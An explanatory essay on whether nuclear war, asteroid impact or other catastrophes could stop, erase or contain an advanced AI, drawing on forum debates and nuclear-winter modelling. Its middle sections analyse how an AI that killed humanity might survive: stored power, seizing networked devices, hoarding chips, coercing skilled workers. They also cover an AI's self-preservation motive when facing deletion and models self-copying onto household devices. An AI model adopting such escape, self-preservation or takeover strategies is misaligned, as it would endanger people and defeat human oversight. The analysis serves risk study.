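# Whether nuclear war, asteroid impact or other global catastrophes could kill or contain an advanced AI

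## What it would mean to kill or contain an AI

Global catastrophes are events, such as nuclear war, a large asteroid impact or an engineered pandemic, that could kill a large part of humanity or bring down the institutions and industries that keep people alive. Researchers have mostly studied how they would harm people, through burns, fallout, failed harvests or disease. An artificial intelligence (AI) system isn't vulnerable to these harms, but it needs electricity, working chips and eventually an industry that can replace chips and power equipment, all of which a catastrophe can also destroy. The practical question is whether people who had lost control of an AI could count on such damage, accidental or deliberate, to stop it.

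An AI has no single body, so what "kill" and "contain" could mean depends on what the AI physically consists of.

### The layers an AI rests on

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. A developer trains the model by passing text, images or other data through it and adjusting the weights until its outputs improve. After training, the weights sit in a file that anyone with access can copy and store. The file does nothing until it is loaded into the memory of powered hardware, where software combines the weights with a user's input to produce an answer. A model in that state is a running copy. Stored weights that are not running, but that someone or something could run later, are a dormant copy.

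A running copy of an AI model depends on several layers of physical infrastructure. It runs on accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs and TPUs built for the calculations AI models need. The accelerators sit in servers, and the servers sit in data centres, large buildings with cooling plant to remove the heat. Electricity comes mostly from the public grid, with batteries and generators as backup. Networks inside the building connect accelerators that share one model, and the model cannot run without these connections. External links carry requests and answers. If those links fail, the model can keep computing, but nobody far away can use it and it can do nothing far away.

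An AI also depends on the technicians who replace failed parts, the grid operators who balance electricity supply and demand, and the drivers who bring fuel for the generators. It depends, too, on the industry that makes the replacement parts. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes what an AI population would need in order to grow on today's kind of hardware: mines for high-purity quartz, plants that turn the quartz into silicon wafers, lithography machines that etch the wafers into chips, and construction of data centres and power stations. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that only a few companies work at each step of the advanced chip supply chain, that the steps are spread across the world, and that much of the knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship.

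Failures in these layers take effect at different speeds. A power cut stops a running copy within moments unless backup power takes over. Losing technicians might make little difference for a while. Destroying every chip factory would not immediately stop any model, but accelerators wear out within years and nobody could replace them.

### Five outcomes

If a catastrophe breaks some of these layers and the AI goes silent, at least five different things could have happened, though an observer might call it dead.

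The least drastic outcome is that all running copies stop. Each copy needs weights, hardware, cooling and power, so losing any one of these at every site is enough. This outcome is also the easiest to undo. Once power returns, operators reload the weights and restart the AI, as they do after ordinary outages.

An AI that has been stopped can be recovered if dormant copies remain, so whether any survive has to be checked separately. A dormant copy needs no power, cooling, network or technicians until someone wants to run it again, and one readable copy anywhere is enough to preserve the model. This is the main reason why stopping an AI differs from erasing it. A catastrophe can stop an AI by breaking one layer it needs to run, as long as that layer fails everywhere, but it has to reach every copy to erase the AI.

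It is therefore much harder for a catastrophe to eliminate every copy permanently, at least when the copies are many and scattered. If a catastrophe has a 90% chance of destroying each of 100 copies, independently of the rest, the chance that it destroys them all is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. But copies stored together are not independent. If the same 100 copies sit in three buildings, and each building independently has a 90% chance of destruction, the chance of total loss is 0.9^3, or about 73%. Estimating the chance of total loss therefore requires knowing what the copies have in common, as well as how many there are. A copy can also be lost without physical damage, for example if it is encrypted and the key is lost.

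An AI might also survive but be contained, meaning that some copies still run but the damage has cut them off from the outside world or left them unable to obtain the hardware and power to grow. This could happen, for example, to an AI in a data centre that has its own power plant but is in a region whose communications have failed. In AI safety, "containment" often means deliberate confinement by the people in charge, but here it includes any damage with the same effect, intended or not. Containment may end if communications are restored. If they are not, a contained AI that depends on imported parts will eventually stop running.

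Finally, delay means slowing the development of AI, whatever happens to existing models. A war that destroyed the leading chip factories could set back the training of new models by years while every existing model kept running. A disaster could also destroy many models but cause little delay. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models on prominent benchmarks. If a disaster erased every closed model but spared the open ones and the machines to run them, the survivors would have lost less than a year of progress by that measure. They might still struggle to train a successor, which takes far more hardware than running a finished model.

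AI companies already routinely keep dormant copies of their models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic pledged to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of those it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gave was to be able to make old models available again. Anthropic described preserving the weights as a small, low-cost step, whereas the cost of keeping models available to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number. A retired model may also still be running. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired that model on 5 January 2026 but kept it running for paying subscribers. The pledge offers limited protection against catastrophe because it lapses if the company ceases to exist, and a disaster that wrecked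 civilisation would probably end Anthropic as well.

### How large the file is, and what it takes to run it

Erasure looks harder still once one works out how small these files are. Mistral (2026), a French AI company, lists 1.05 trillion parameters for its Large 4 model. A parameter is one of the numbers in the weights, and developers usually store each in one or two bytes, depending on how much precision they want to keep. The sum is short:

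- at one byte each, 1.05 trillion parameters take up 1.05 trillion bytes, or 1.05 terabytes;
- at two bytes each, they take up 2.1 terabytes.

The sizes of smaller models support the method. Simon Willison's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) gives 242 gigabytes for a model with 119 billion parameters, or about two bytes per parameter. *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, gives about 134 gigabytes for the raw weights of that 128-billion-parameter model, or a little over one byte per parameter.

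One to two terabytes fits on a single consumer hard disk. Copying the smaller version over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about two hours and twenty minutes.

The release of Large 4 also shows how quickly a model can become impossible to erase. Mistral's *Changelog* (2026) records a public preview on 6 October 2026, with open weights "coming soon". Outsiders could then send requests to running copies but could not download the weights, so a fire in the few storage rooms that held them might have erased the model. On 29 October, the weights became available on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models (news.at, *Mistral Large 4*). Anyone could now keep a copy, and there is no central register of who has one. Developers cannot recall weights after release (*International AI Safety Report 2026*; *Beyond the Binary*, 2026). Mistral deprecated the previous model, Large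 3 (Mistral, 2025), on 31 October 2026, but people who had downloaded its weights still have them.

Running the model quickly requires holding all its weights in the accelerators' own memory. Large 4 is a "mixture of experts", a model made up of many specialised sub-networks. According to news.at, it uses only four of its 128 experts, plus a shared one, at each step of the calculation, so about 52 billion parameters are active at a time. This reduces the arithmetic but barely reduces the memory needed, because the next step may use different experts.

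Mistral states that the older Large 3, stored at one byte per parameter, can run on one server with eight H200 accelerators. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the server has about 1.13 terabytes. Large 3 needs 675 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and 1.35 terabytes at two, which requires more than one server. Large 4 would fill almost the whole server even at one byte, leaving little space for the working memory that grows as the model reads and writes. Every example in its model card uses eight GPUs, news.at reports, and Mistral also offers a compressed version for newer Nvidia chips.

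A stored copy of a model is of little use without a server of a kind few households own, several kilowatts of steady power, cooling, compatible software, and someone who can put these together. But a single surviving server of the right type would be enough to run one model without a giant data centre, and ordinary processors with enough memory could also run it, though far more slowly. A catastrophe that ended AI as a worldwide service could easily leave a few machines on which a determined group could run a model again.

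### Dependent and self-sufficient AI

Everything above applies only if people are there to restore the power and load the file. If they are not, what happens to an AI depends on how much it relies on human labour. It helps to define the two extremes of that reliance before judging where any system falls between them.

A dependent AI is one that stops, soon or eventually, without human labour. A data centre with solar panels and a store of spare parts might run for some time after its staff had gone, but it would still be dependent. Self-sufficient AI means AI systems with the machines, power and industry to keep running and multiplying if every human died. Cotra introduced the term in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence as a more concrete milestone than "artificial general intelligence". Her test requires the AIs to maintain, repair and in time replace the equipment that keeps them going,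 and to be able to go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely.

On this definition, an AI's self-sufficiency depends partly on what people have already built and handed over, not on intelligence alone. Cotra considers a system that could run the whole industrial chain through robots, in a world where people still build and maintain the power plants by hand. If those people died, the system might struggle to build the robots in time to save the grid.

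Between the two ends, the useful measure is how many people an AI still needs and how skilled they have to be. In their interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss a scenario in which a thousand unskilled workers sustain an AI population that directs them through the cameras and earpieces they wear. Lee expects an arrangement like this to become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people because the work is spread around the world. If a needed material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the part of the job that robots cannot. Cotra thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, and she expects a period beforehand when nobody can be sure whether the few remaining workers are indispensable.

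Today's AI systems undoubtedly depend on people to keep running. Cotra writes that AIs clearly lack the capabilities needed for self-sufficiency, and AI Impacts calls current systems "nowhere close" to it, since people run the power plants and make the spare parts. Anthropic reports experiments which suggest that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens. These copies would not need a data centre, but they would still depend on mains electricity and on devices from factories that people staff.

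Where an AI lies on this range can reverse the effect of a disaster. If a plague killed every human but harmed no machine, today's AI would run until the grid failed and the backup fuel ran out. Copies would remain intact on disks, but nobody would be left to load them. A self-sufficient AI would by definition survive the same plague. An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) is a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground that drives damaging currents through wires. If an EMP ruined electronics across the whole world but left people alive, today's AI would stop at once, but people could rebuild the machines and restart it if some disks survived. A self-sufficient AI might fare worse, because the pulse would hit its chips, power supply and repair robots together, and there might be no one else willing to rebuild them.

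## Arguments about whether an AI could outlast the people who run it

People who argue that an AI would outlive its operators start from the differences between software and bodies. An AI has no biological needs, its copies are exact and can exist in many places at once, and a stored copy can remain usable for years with almost no resources. All of this is true of today's models, but people disagree about how much it would help an AI once its operators were gone.

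### Why software might be harder to kill than people

An AI's lack of biological needs would help it most in a disaster that kills people but spares machines, such as a famine or a pandemic. But some of an AI's own needs are stricter than ours. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexei Turchin, who writes on global catastrophic risks, notes that an AI, unlike people, needs a constant supply of electricity. A person can go for weeks without food, and people lived without electricity for nearly all of history. People would therefore be more likely than an AI to survive a disaster that knocked out the power grid but spared crops.

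Exact copying is a stronger advantage. Children and students carry on only part of what a person was, but a copied weights file is the same model to the last digit. Losing the original costs nothing except any notes and records the AI kept elsewhere. *Survival Strategies* (2008), a paper on the mathematics of surviving indefinitely, helps to show how much this is worth. Something that runs a 10% risk of destruction every century has about a 35% chance of lasting ten centuries and about a 0.5% chance of lasting fifty. Any constant risk, however small, leads to near-certain destruction in the end. To have a real chance of lasting forever, a thing has to keep reducing its risk, and fast enough. If r₁ is the risk in the first century, r₂ the risk in the second for anything that got through the first, and so on, the chance of lasting forever is

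(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

and this is above zero only if the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite.

Adding independent copies can lower an AI's risk of dying out, provided that the survival of any one copy counts as success. Suppose an AI has one copy in the first century, two in the second, three in the third and so on, and each copy has a 10% chance of being destroyed in any given century. The chance of losing every copy is then 10% in the first century, 1% in the second and 0.1% in the third. If this pattern continues forever, the AI has about an 89% chance of never dying out.

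But something has to make those extra copies and replace the ones that fail. Data centre staff now do this routinely. Without people, the AI would need its own machines to do the work and a supply of new disks, and whether it could have them is the question in dispute. Exact copies also share every weakness, so they are less likely to fail independently. An attack that corrupts one may corrupt the rest, and if they all need the same kind of accelerator, none can run after the last accelerator of that kind fails.

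An AI can shut down during a catastrophe and resume years later only if something that can restart it still works. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks down opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records four speakers who expect AI to carry life from Earth into space, partly because machines can hibernate and repair themselves. For an AI, hibernation could mean that a running copy switches off most of its hardware to save power, while a small part stays on to restart the rest. A dormant copy has no such part, so it stays inactive until it is loaded by a person or by a powered machine that somebody set up beforehand.

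### Von Neumann's Ark

One way around the problem is to build the missing machines while people are still alive. In *An Artificial Intelligence That Simulates Human Working Memory*, Reser (2022) proposes a "von Neumann's Ark", an AI that people would build to outlive humanity. It is named after John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked out in theory how a machine could build copies of itself. The ark would have to act without supervision, obtain its own energy, handle physical objects, repair itself and replicate. Acting without supervision mostly requires software, but the other abilities also require machinery and materials.

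*About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018), mainly a paper on mathematical logic, describes a similar plan. If global warming made the Earth uninhabitable for a thousand years or more, a fleet of computers and robots would restore the climate over several thousand years and then repopulate the planet from frozen embryos of humans and other mammals. Electronic computers have existed for less than a century, so nobody has kept one running for more than a small fraction of the time this plan requires, let alone without staff.

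Replication might let an AI outlast its makers even if no single machine lasts. Some writers expect a von Neumann probe, a self-replicating spacecraft controlled by an AI, to spread through a whole galaxy long after its makers have died out. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) accepts that a probe's descendants might survive much longer than the species that launched it, but argues that they could face the same limits on long-term survival as living things and might find it almost as hard to spread. Like living things, the probes would have to find energy and raw materials, and accidents would end some of their lines.

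An ark could also destroy itself. According to *Survival Strategies*, a single intelligent system with no spare copies has to lower its risk by continually improving its understanding of its surroundings. If it rewrites itself as it learns, a bad change could be fatal. The paper connects this to the halting problem, Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A system can check particular changes to itself, but no test is certain to catch every fatal one. An ark made of many separate systems would be safer, as long as they didn't all adopt the same change.

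An AI might still survive in an ark, but it would depend on industry that people had deliberately given it. An AI that killed its makers today would not have that industry.

### Whether an AI that killed everyone would doom itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts accepts that humans could lose this way but denies that the AI would have won, because both sides can lose a conflict. In a society like the present one, the AI would have killed the workforce that keeps it running.

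According to this argument, the AI would first have trouble getting electricity, because nobody would be left to run the power plants or make spare parts for the grid. Later it would need new GPUs, which AI Impacts says last about five to seven years, and making them would require the scattered chip industry already described. Other organisations have found that industry's unwritten know-how difficult to copy even while the engineers who hold it were alive.

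An AI that could do all this work itself could outlast the people who run it, but AI Impacts argues that it couldn't be sure of its ability without trying. Even if it knew everything ever published about chip-making, an AI that had never made a chip would be risking its future on untested skills. Excellent robots would reduce the risk but not remove it, because even people with fully capable hands have to learn a trade.

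An AI that was 98% sure of getting each of fifty unfamiliar processes right on the first attempt would have only about a 36% chance of getting all fifty right. But it could survive a failed first attempt if the machines people left behind kept working long enough for it to try again.

AI Impacts considers whether an AI could first practise surviving without people, and argues that people would notice. An AI that lies about its intentions may be very hard to catch, but one that makes semiconductors or maintains its own grid would not be. Asking an AI to show that it could recreate itself, for instance by designing von Neumann probes, would be obviously dangerous. This argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that practising would arouse suspicion. Companies might hand the running of factories and power networks to AI systems as ordinary business, and the AI would then learn the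 skills openly, with its owners' encouragement.

An AI could also keep the skilled workers alive and persuade or force them to work until it has learned what they know. AI Impacts agrees that this could succeed, but thinks that winning over every necessary person, across many countries and perhaps many ideologies, would be much harder than winning over a chosen few. This would still be a disaster for the people involved, but the AI would not be killing everyone, at least not yet, so the scenario isn't a counterexample to the argument.

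One commenter on the post agrees that a power-seeking AI would need the Earth to stay hospitable to humans for more than zero days, and finds it interesting to ask how many more. But the commenter complains that the post never considers the problem from the AI's side. They argue that someone who imagined being the AI, and really wanted to solve these problems, would soon find partial solutions that the post overlooks. The criticism has some force, because a list of obstacles doesn't show how long they would delay a capable and determined AI.

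When *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* appeared on the forum LessWrong, readers suggested several such solutions. ("TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution.) The AI might find a much simpler way to make computing hardware, or it might already have enough automated industry to give it years to learn repairs. One reader strongly doubted that any human know-how would be unrecoverable for an AI that knew it had once existed and could sense and handle things at least as well as people. The second condition is demanding because it assumes that the AI already has the robots.

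Another reader objected that an AI able to kill everyone instantly would already have secured its independence, and would probably foresee such an obvious mistake. The reader didn't expect an AI to gain these powers within days, but thought a year or two of rapid self-improvement might be enough, especially with human help and custom chips.

The AI in this objection is stronger than the one in the argument. AI Impacts starts from society roughly as it is, whereas the reader starts from an AI that can kill everybody at once and infers that it can also look after itself. That inference isn't safe, because wrecking a chip factory takes far less skill than running one. An AI could gain the power to destroy things long before it could replace them.

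### What would keep running without people

In an online exchange, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern disputed an opponent's claim that an AI that killed everyone would shut off soon afterwards, when the electricity failed. Gwern replied that the electrical system would last quite a while, especially with no people drawing on it. He wrote that nuclear and hydroelectric plants can run by themselves for weeks or months, and that solar panels will go on indefinitely, as will radioisotope generators, which turn the heat of decaying radioactive material into electricity.

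Some power sources, such as solar panels and radioisotope generators, would outlast the grid, but they would not supply power indefinitely. Solar panels produce nothing at night, and the electronics that convert their output tend to wear out before the panels do. Radioisotope generators weaken as their fuel decays, and they typically supply a few hundred watts or less, while a server for a large model needs several kilowatts.

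Gwern also argued that an AI planning this would prepare for it. It could store energy or acquire its own facilities, and an AI in a data centre with a dedicated nuclear plant would have little need for the wider grid. It could also take over networked devices and use them to run parts of the grid, or at least to shut the grid down in an orderly way. Most importantly, the AI would need only one working site from which to rebuild, in a world that installs more solar panels and automates more work every year. Gwern didn't think this would be the AI's first choice, and compared it to chemotherapy, which nobody wants but which is available if needed.

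His opponent had meant days or weeks when he said "soon" about power, but he allowed that months were plausible. He did not change his position on robots. He thought a site from which to rebuild would need at least a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots with human-level abilities, and no such robots existed at the time. He doubted that if he were the AI, even with control of any 10,000 existing robots, he could easily keep himself running for more than a few years, or eventually make new GPUs.

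Gwern asked why so many robots should all break beyond repair within a few years. He also questioned why the AI would need to make new GPUs quickly. He said it would inherit every chip on the planet, including millions still in their packaging, and that unused chips can last for decades. Another participant objected that a few robots wouldn't be enough in the long run, because the AI would have to maintain the chip factories and the industries that supply them, including producers of ultrapure water and silicon. A defender of Gwern's position guessed in reply that better software would let the AI manage with the old chips until it had technology that made new ones easy to build.

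Both sides are really comparing two lengths of time. An AI on its own survives if

time to rebuild < the shortest of (how long the power lasts, how long the chips last, how long the robots last)

because it stops, or loses its ability to act, as soon as any one of the three runs out. The right-hand side is mostly a matter of fact. Engineers can measure how long a solar farm runs without maintenance or how many stored GPUs still work after twenty years, and anyone can count the robots. Facts of this kind matter even if they settle only part of the dispute. Suppose Gwern is right that the chips would last a century. If the robots last ten years, the AI has ten years to rebuild and not a hundred.

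How long an AI would need to reinvent chip-making depends on how capable one assumes it to be, and nobody can measure this because no such AI exists. Someone who expects it to invent self-replicating machinery within months will think that even a short-lived grid gives it enough time, while someone who expects it to relearn the present industry factory by factory may think that ten years is too short. They could agree on every fact about power plants and GPUs and still disagree about whether the AI survives. The disagreement over tacit knowledge is partly factual, because the failures of human firms to copy one another are evidence, though only about human learners.

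Turchin argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that an AI could rule the world without people only if it had robotic infrastructure that worked independently of them. Without robots, it could kill everyone and itself along with them, or it could rule over people it forced to work for it. In some accounts of AI takeover, this infrastructure is nanotechnology, in the form of microscopic machines that copy themselves. Turchin considers nanotechnology the best candidate but thinks ordinary robots could also serve if they built more robots.

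Turchin guesses that such a build-up might take about a year, which would be very fast by historical standards, with chip factories as the main difficulty. He thinks it would have to grow to a size comparable with the world economy. This is much larger than Gwern's single site because Gwern is asking what an AI needs to avoid dying out, while Turchin's AI has to control the planet and withstand retaliation. Turchin also expects people to see and attack a conventional robot industry before it is finished. A modest site may be enough for an AI that only has to survive, provided that it can rebuild before the machines there fail.

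### What dependence does to an AI's motives

If an AI needs people to keep it running and has long-term goals, it has a reason to keep those people alive. The same reason applies to disasters it has no part in causing. A nuclear war between two governments would threaten the AI's power and spare parts, so the AI should want to prevent it, whether or not it cares about the victims. This reason weakens as the AI becomes self-sufficient.

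An AI has a reason to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone as long as it is more likely to achieve its goals if people survive. That reason weakens as its chance of succeeding without people rises. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of success if people survive. If its chance without them is 1%, the catastrophe would eliminate nearly all of its chance of success. If its chance without them is 50%, it would lose little. At 70%, the AI would do better without people, even though it would still have a 30% chance of failing.

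An AI that depends on people has a motive not to harm them, but that motive can also reverse if the AI is unlikely to survive even without a catastrophe. If it expects its developers to delete it next week, its chance of surviving without a catastrophe is close to zero, and even a 5% chance of surviving one might look attractive if it can find no better escape. Threatening to shut down a dependent AI could therefore weaken its motive not to harm people.

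An AI that depends on human workers also has reason to protect only as many people as it needs. If the work takes tens of millions of people in many countries, as Timothy B. Lee thinks, the AI has reason to preserve something like the present economy. If a thousand workers were enough, it would have no such reason to protect anyone else. One reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* expected that even a greedy AI would find it most efficient to keep some humans around while it became self-sufficient, possibly for generations, but such an AI could still kill most of humanity.

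Some people want to preserve this mutual dependence as a kind of deterrent. Nuclear deterrence works only if the victim of an attack is able and willing to strike back, whereas an AI that killed the people who maintain it would fail without anyone having to decide to retaliate. To preserve this dependence, governments could delay handing critical infrastructure to AI systems, tightly control the supply of chips, or require data centres to be built so that they can't operate without human workers. But a dependent AI has good reason to end its dependence, and companies that want to save on labour would be helping it do so.

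An AI might also not care whether it survives. AI Impacts raises this objection itself and replies that the scenario it is criticising assumes an AI with long-term goals, which the AI couldn't pursue if it were destroyed. If the AI has no such goals, the argument about self-destruction no longer applies, but there is also much less reason to expect an attack. The usual reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. This applies less to an AI without long-term goals. AI Impacts admits that murder-suicide happens among humans and that an AI might do the equivalent.

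How dangerous an AI is when it is indifferent to its own survival depends on its goal. *Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes designing AI that places no value on its own continued existence, and gives the example of a system that has spent five years preserving and expanding human knowledge. An ordinary AI might try to look indispensable. The indifferent one would help a better successor take over, though it might still resist a shutdown that it judged harmful to the goal. It would also have strong reason to oppose a nuclear war, which would destroy the knowledge and the people who use it. An indifferent AI is dangerous if the end of humanity would fulfil its goal. For example, if it were told to minimise future warming caused by humans and took the instruction literally, it could succeed completely by ending humanity. Its dependence on people to keep it running would not deter it, because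 it would not mind shutting down afterwards.

Mistakes are harder to rule out, because an AI acts on its own estimate of its chances. If it overrates its skills, it may destroy its workforce and find out too late that it still needed them. A commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* describes such an accident. The AI is a successor to ChaosGPT, an experimental agent whose creator told it to destroy humanity. Playing the villain without thinking ahead, it seizes computing power, communications and electricity and does terrible damage. Later it needs maintenance and tries to call for help, but the phones are dead and nobody answers. The commenter suspects that AI capable of this much harm may arrive before AI capable of protecting its own interests. In that case, the AI would not last because it depended on people, but that dependence would not have prevented the catastrophe.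 Such a misjudgement may be most likely in the period Ajeya Cotra expects, when nobody can tell whether AI still needs the last human workers.

The calculation is more complicated still if there are several AIs. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. Leaving people alive lowers s for an AI that fears this, so it may prefer to act before it is fully self-sufficient. But dependent AIs that share a grid and a chip supply all lose if one of them wrecks either, so they have reason to watch one another and to warn people.

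This shared interest ends if one AI becomes self-sufficient before the others, because a catastrophe that stopped all its rivals could then leave it better off. Having more AIs also makes it more likely that at least one is reckless or mistaken. If each of ten AIs had an independent 2% chance of being willing to cause a catastrophe despite its dependence, the chance that at least one was willing would be about 18%.

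## Models of nuclear war, asteroid impact and other catastrophes

How long an AI could run after a catastrophe depends on which of the things it needs are lost. Scientists have simulated several kinds of catastrophe in detail, but mainly to study the effects on people and crops, not computers. Their models track smoke, sunlight, temperature and harvests, so they give a fair idea of what would happen to the people who run the machines. One group has also worked out how a darkened sky would affect solar and wind power. Any conclusion about data centres, disks and chip factories is an inference from these results.

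### How a war could darken the sky

The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion ignites things kilometres away. The blast wave then breaks buildings open and starts more fires in the wreckage, though it can also blow some out. If enough fires merge, they form a firestorm, in which a single column of hot air draws in wind from every side and carries the smoke upwards.

The smoke's effects depend on how high it rises. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain washes most smoke out within about a week. The stratosphere above it has almost no rain, so fine particles can stay there for years. Black soot also absorbs sunlight, which warms the surrounding air and makes it rise further, a process called self-lofting. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, gives the example of smoke from Australian wildfires,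 which climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020. Soot at that height spreads around the world, so a war between two countries could dim the sky over every country.

Modellers measure the soot from a nuclear war in teragrams (Tg), each equal to a million tonnes. They commonly study a range from 5 Tg, for a war between India and Pakistan, to 150 Tg, for one in which the United States and its allies fight Russia. A climate model calculates the changes in sunlight, temperature and rain, and models of crops and fisheries use these to estimate how much food would be lost.

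| Soot | Warheads on cities | Killed directly | Crop calories lost worldwide | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100, of 15 kilotons each | 27 million | about 7% | 255 million |
| 47 Tg | 500, of 100 kilotons each | 164 million | up to 50% | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400, of 100 kilotons each | 360 million | about 90% | 5.3 billion |

In the 150 Tg case, the average temperature over farmland falls by as much as 14.8°C. For comparison, the whole planet was about 5°C colder than now in the last ice age. Sunlight over the same farmland falls by up to 130 watts per square metre, from a normal average of under 200. In the 5 Tg case, the temperature falls by 1.5°C and sunlight by 10 watts per square metre. The cooling is worst in the first year or two and takes more than a decade to fade.

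The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food, that farmers divert half of their animals' grain to people, and that each country shares out its food to keep as many people alive as possible. They leave out greenhouses, hardier crops and unusual foods such as seaweed, any of which could reduce deaths, as well as radioactive fallout and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would increase deaths. The figure of 5.3 billion people without food is therefore a rough estimate. It is based on a world population of 6.7 billion, so about one person in five would still have food.

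Some dangers to people would hardly affect machines. Soot heats the stratosphere, by up to 80°C at some altitudes in some simulations, which speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone and lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. The ultraviolet light would not affect servers inside buildings, but it would make outdoor plastics age faster, including the insulation on some cables.

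### How much soot would rise

Scientists largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth severely, but they disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would put there. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a city fire and its plume and found little risk of a nuclear winter. Critics objected that the simulated plume was dry. Water vapour gives off heat when it condenses, and according to the National Academies this can lift a plume by several kilometres. A relative humidity of about 50% may be enough to carry soot into the stratosphere, and most of the world is that humid for most of the year. But the moisture can also form rain, which washes out some of the soot before it reaches the stratosphere.

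How cities would burn is also uncertain. The Nagasaki bomb burned about a quarter as much area as the Hiroshima bomb, possibly because there was less to burn and hills shielded parts of the city from the flash. Modern cities contain different materials than they did in 1945, and nobody knows how well rubble burns compared with standing buildings.

The Australian wildfires provide a rare measurement of how much smoke from large fires reaches the stratosphere. The National Academies estimate that the fires produced about 7.5 Tg of fine particles at the surface and put about 1.1 Tg into the stratosphere. Allowing for the large errors in both numbers, they put the average share at 28%, plus or minus 27 percentage points, although dividing one central estimate by the other gives only 15%. The share could therefore be close to nothing or more than half, and it may be different for burning cities.

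Some simulations of nuclear war treat the smoke as pure black carbon, the component that absorbs the most sunlight, so it rises quickly and stays up for a long time. Black carbon made up only about 2.5% of the particles in the simulation that best matched the rise of the Australian smoke. City smoke may well contain more, but if it's far from pure, the darkness would be shorter than in those simulations. The war might also be smaller than the 150 Tg case. The National Academies think a country is more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it, and their largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in that case. Halving the number of warheads wouldn't necessarily halve the soot, though. The 150 Tg war uses almost nine times as many warheads as the 47 Tg war but produces only about three times as much soot, presumably because the densest targets burn first.

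Scientists' views on how much a nuclear war would cool the climate tend to differ by employer, a split that Ross (2025) traces to the 1980s in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross argues that the laboratories have an institutional reason for doubt, because a nuclear attack would be a poor strategy if the resulting cooling starved the attacker's own population. The laboratories may have this motive, but that doesn't show their plume calculations are wrong, and scientists who favour disarmament have a stake in finding severe cooling. A United Nations panel expects to report on the question in 2027.

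The less soot a nuclear war sends into the atmosphere, the more it harms machines relative to people. With little soot, far fewer people starve, but the bombs destroy just as many power stations, substations and factories. The war would then be a catastrophe mainly for the countries it hits, and those countries contain a large share of the world's computers.

### Electricity under a dim sky

Gwern's argument that solar panels would keep an AI running without people assumes normal sunlight. In *The impact of abrupt sunlight reduction scenarios on renewable energy production*, Varne, Blouin and colleagues calculate how much power solar panels and wind turbines would produce after a war that put 150 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. They used an existing climate simulation to find the sunlight and wind at the sites of real solar and wind farms. They assumed that solar output is proportional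 to sunlight and wind output to the cube of wind speed, so a 13% fall in wind speed reduces wind power by about 35%.

In the first full year after the war, solar farms in the temperate and polar parts of the northern hemisphere produce between 0 and 20% of their normal output. Those in the tropics produce about 45%, because the sun is higher there and its light passes through less soot. Wind power falls to roughly 65% of normal in the north and about 40% in the tropics. A world that ran entirely on renewable energy would lose 59% of its wind and solar output in that year and need 10 or 11 years to recover fully.

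Today's energy system would lose much less. Wind and solar provide only about 5% of the world's primary energy, which includes fuel for cars and heating, so Varne and colleagues do not expect the dimming alone to cause a catastrophic shortage. Data centres run on electricity, and wind and solar provide a larger share of that. If that share is 15%, losing 59% of it removes about 9% of the electricity supply. Fossil-fuel and nuclear plants don't need sunlight, but they need fuel, working power lines and staff. The calculation covers only the weather and assumes that the equipment survives and that somebody maintains it.

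A small AI could probably keep running on solar power despite the dimming, though the dimming would limit how far it could grow. Suppose one server and its cooling draw 10 kilowatts, or 240 kilowatt-hours a day. In a reasonably sunny place under normal conditions, a kilowatt of solar panels produces about 4 kilowatt-hours a day, so the server would need 60 kilowatts of panels, plus batteries for the night. At a tenth of the usual sunlight, it would need 600 kilowatts. A modest 5-megawatt solar farm could still run eight such servers.

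How long sunlight is reduced may be a bigger problem than how much. AI Impacts gives GPUs a working life of five to seven years. The sky would take longer than that to clear, so an AI would have to replace its chips or ration their use in the meantime. Cold would make data centres easier to cool, but Varne and colleagues warn that it could also freeze underground water pipes, and many data centres use water for cooling.

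### Asteroids and large eruptions

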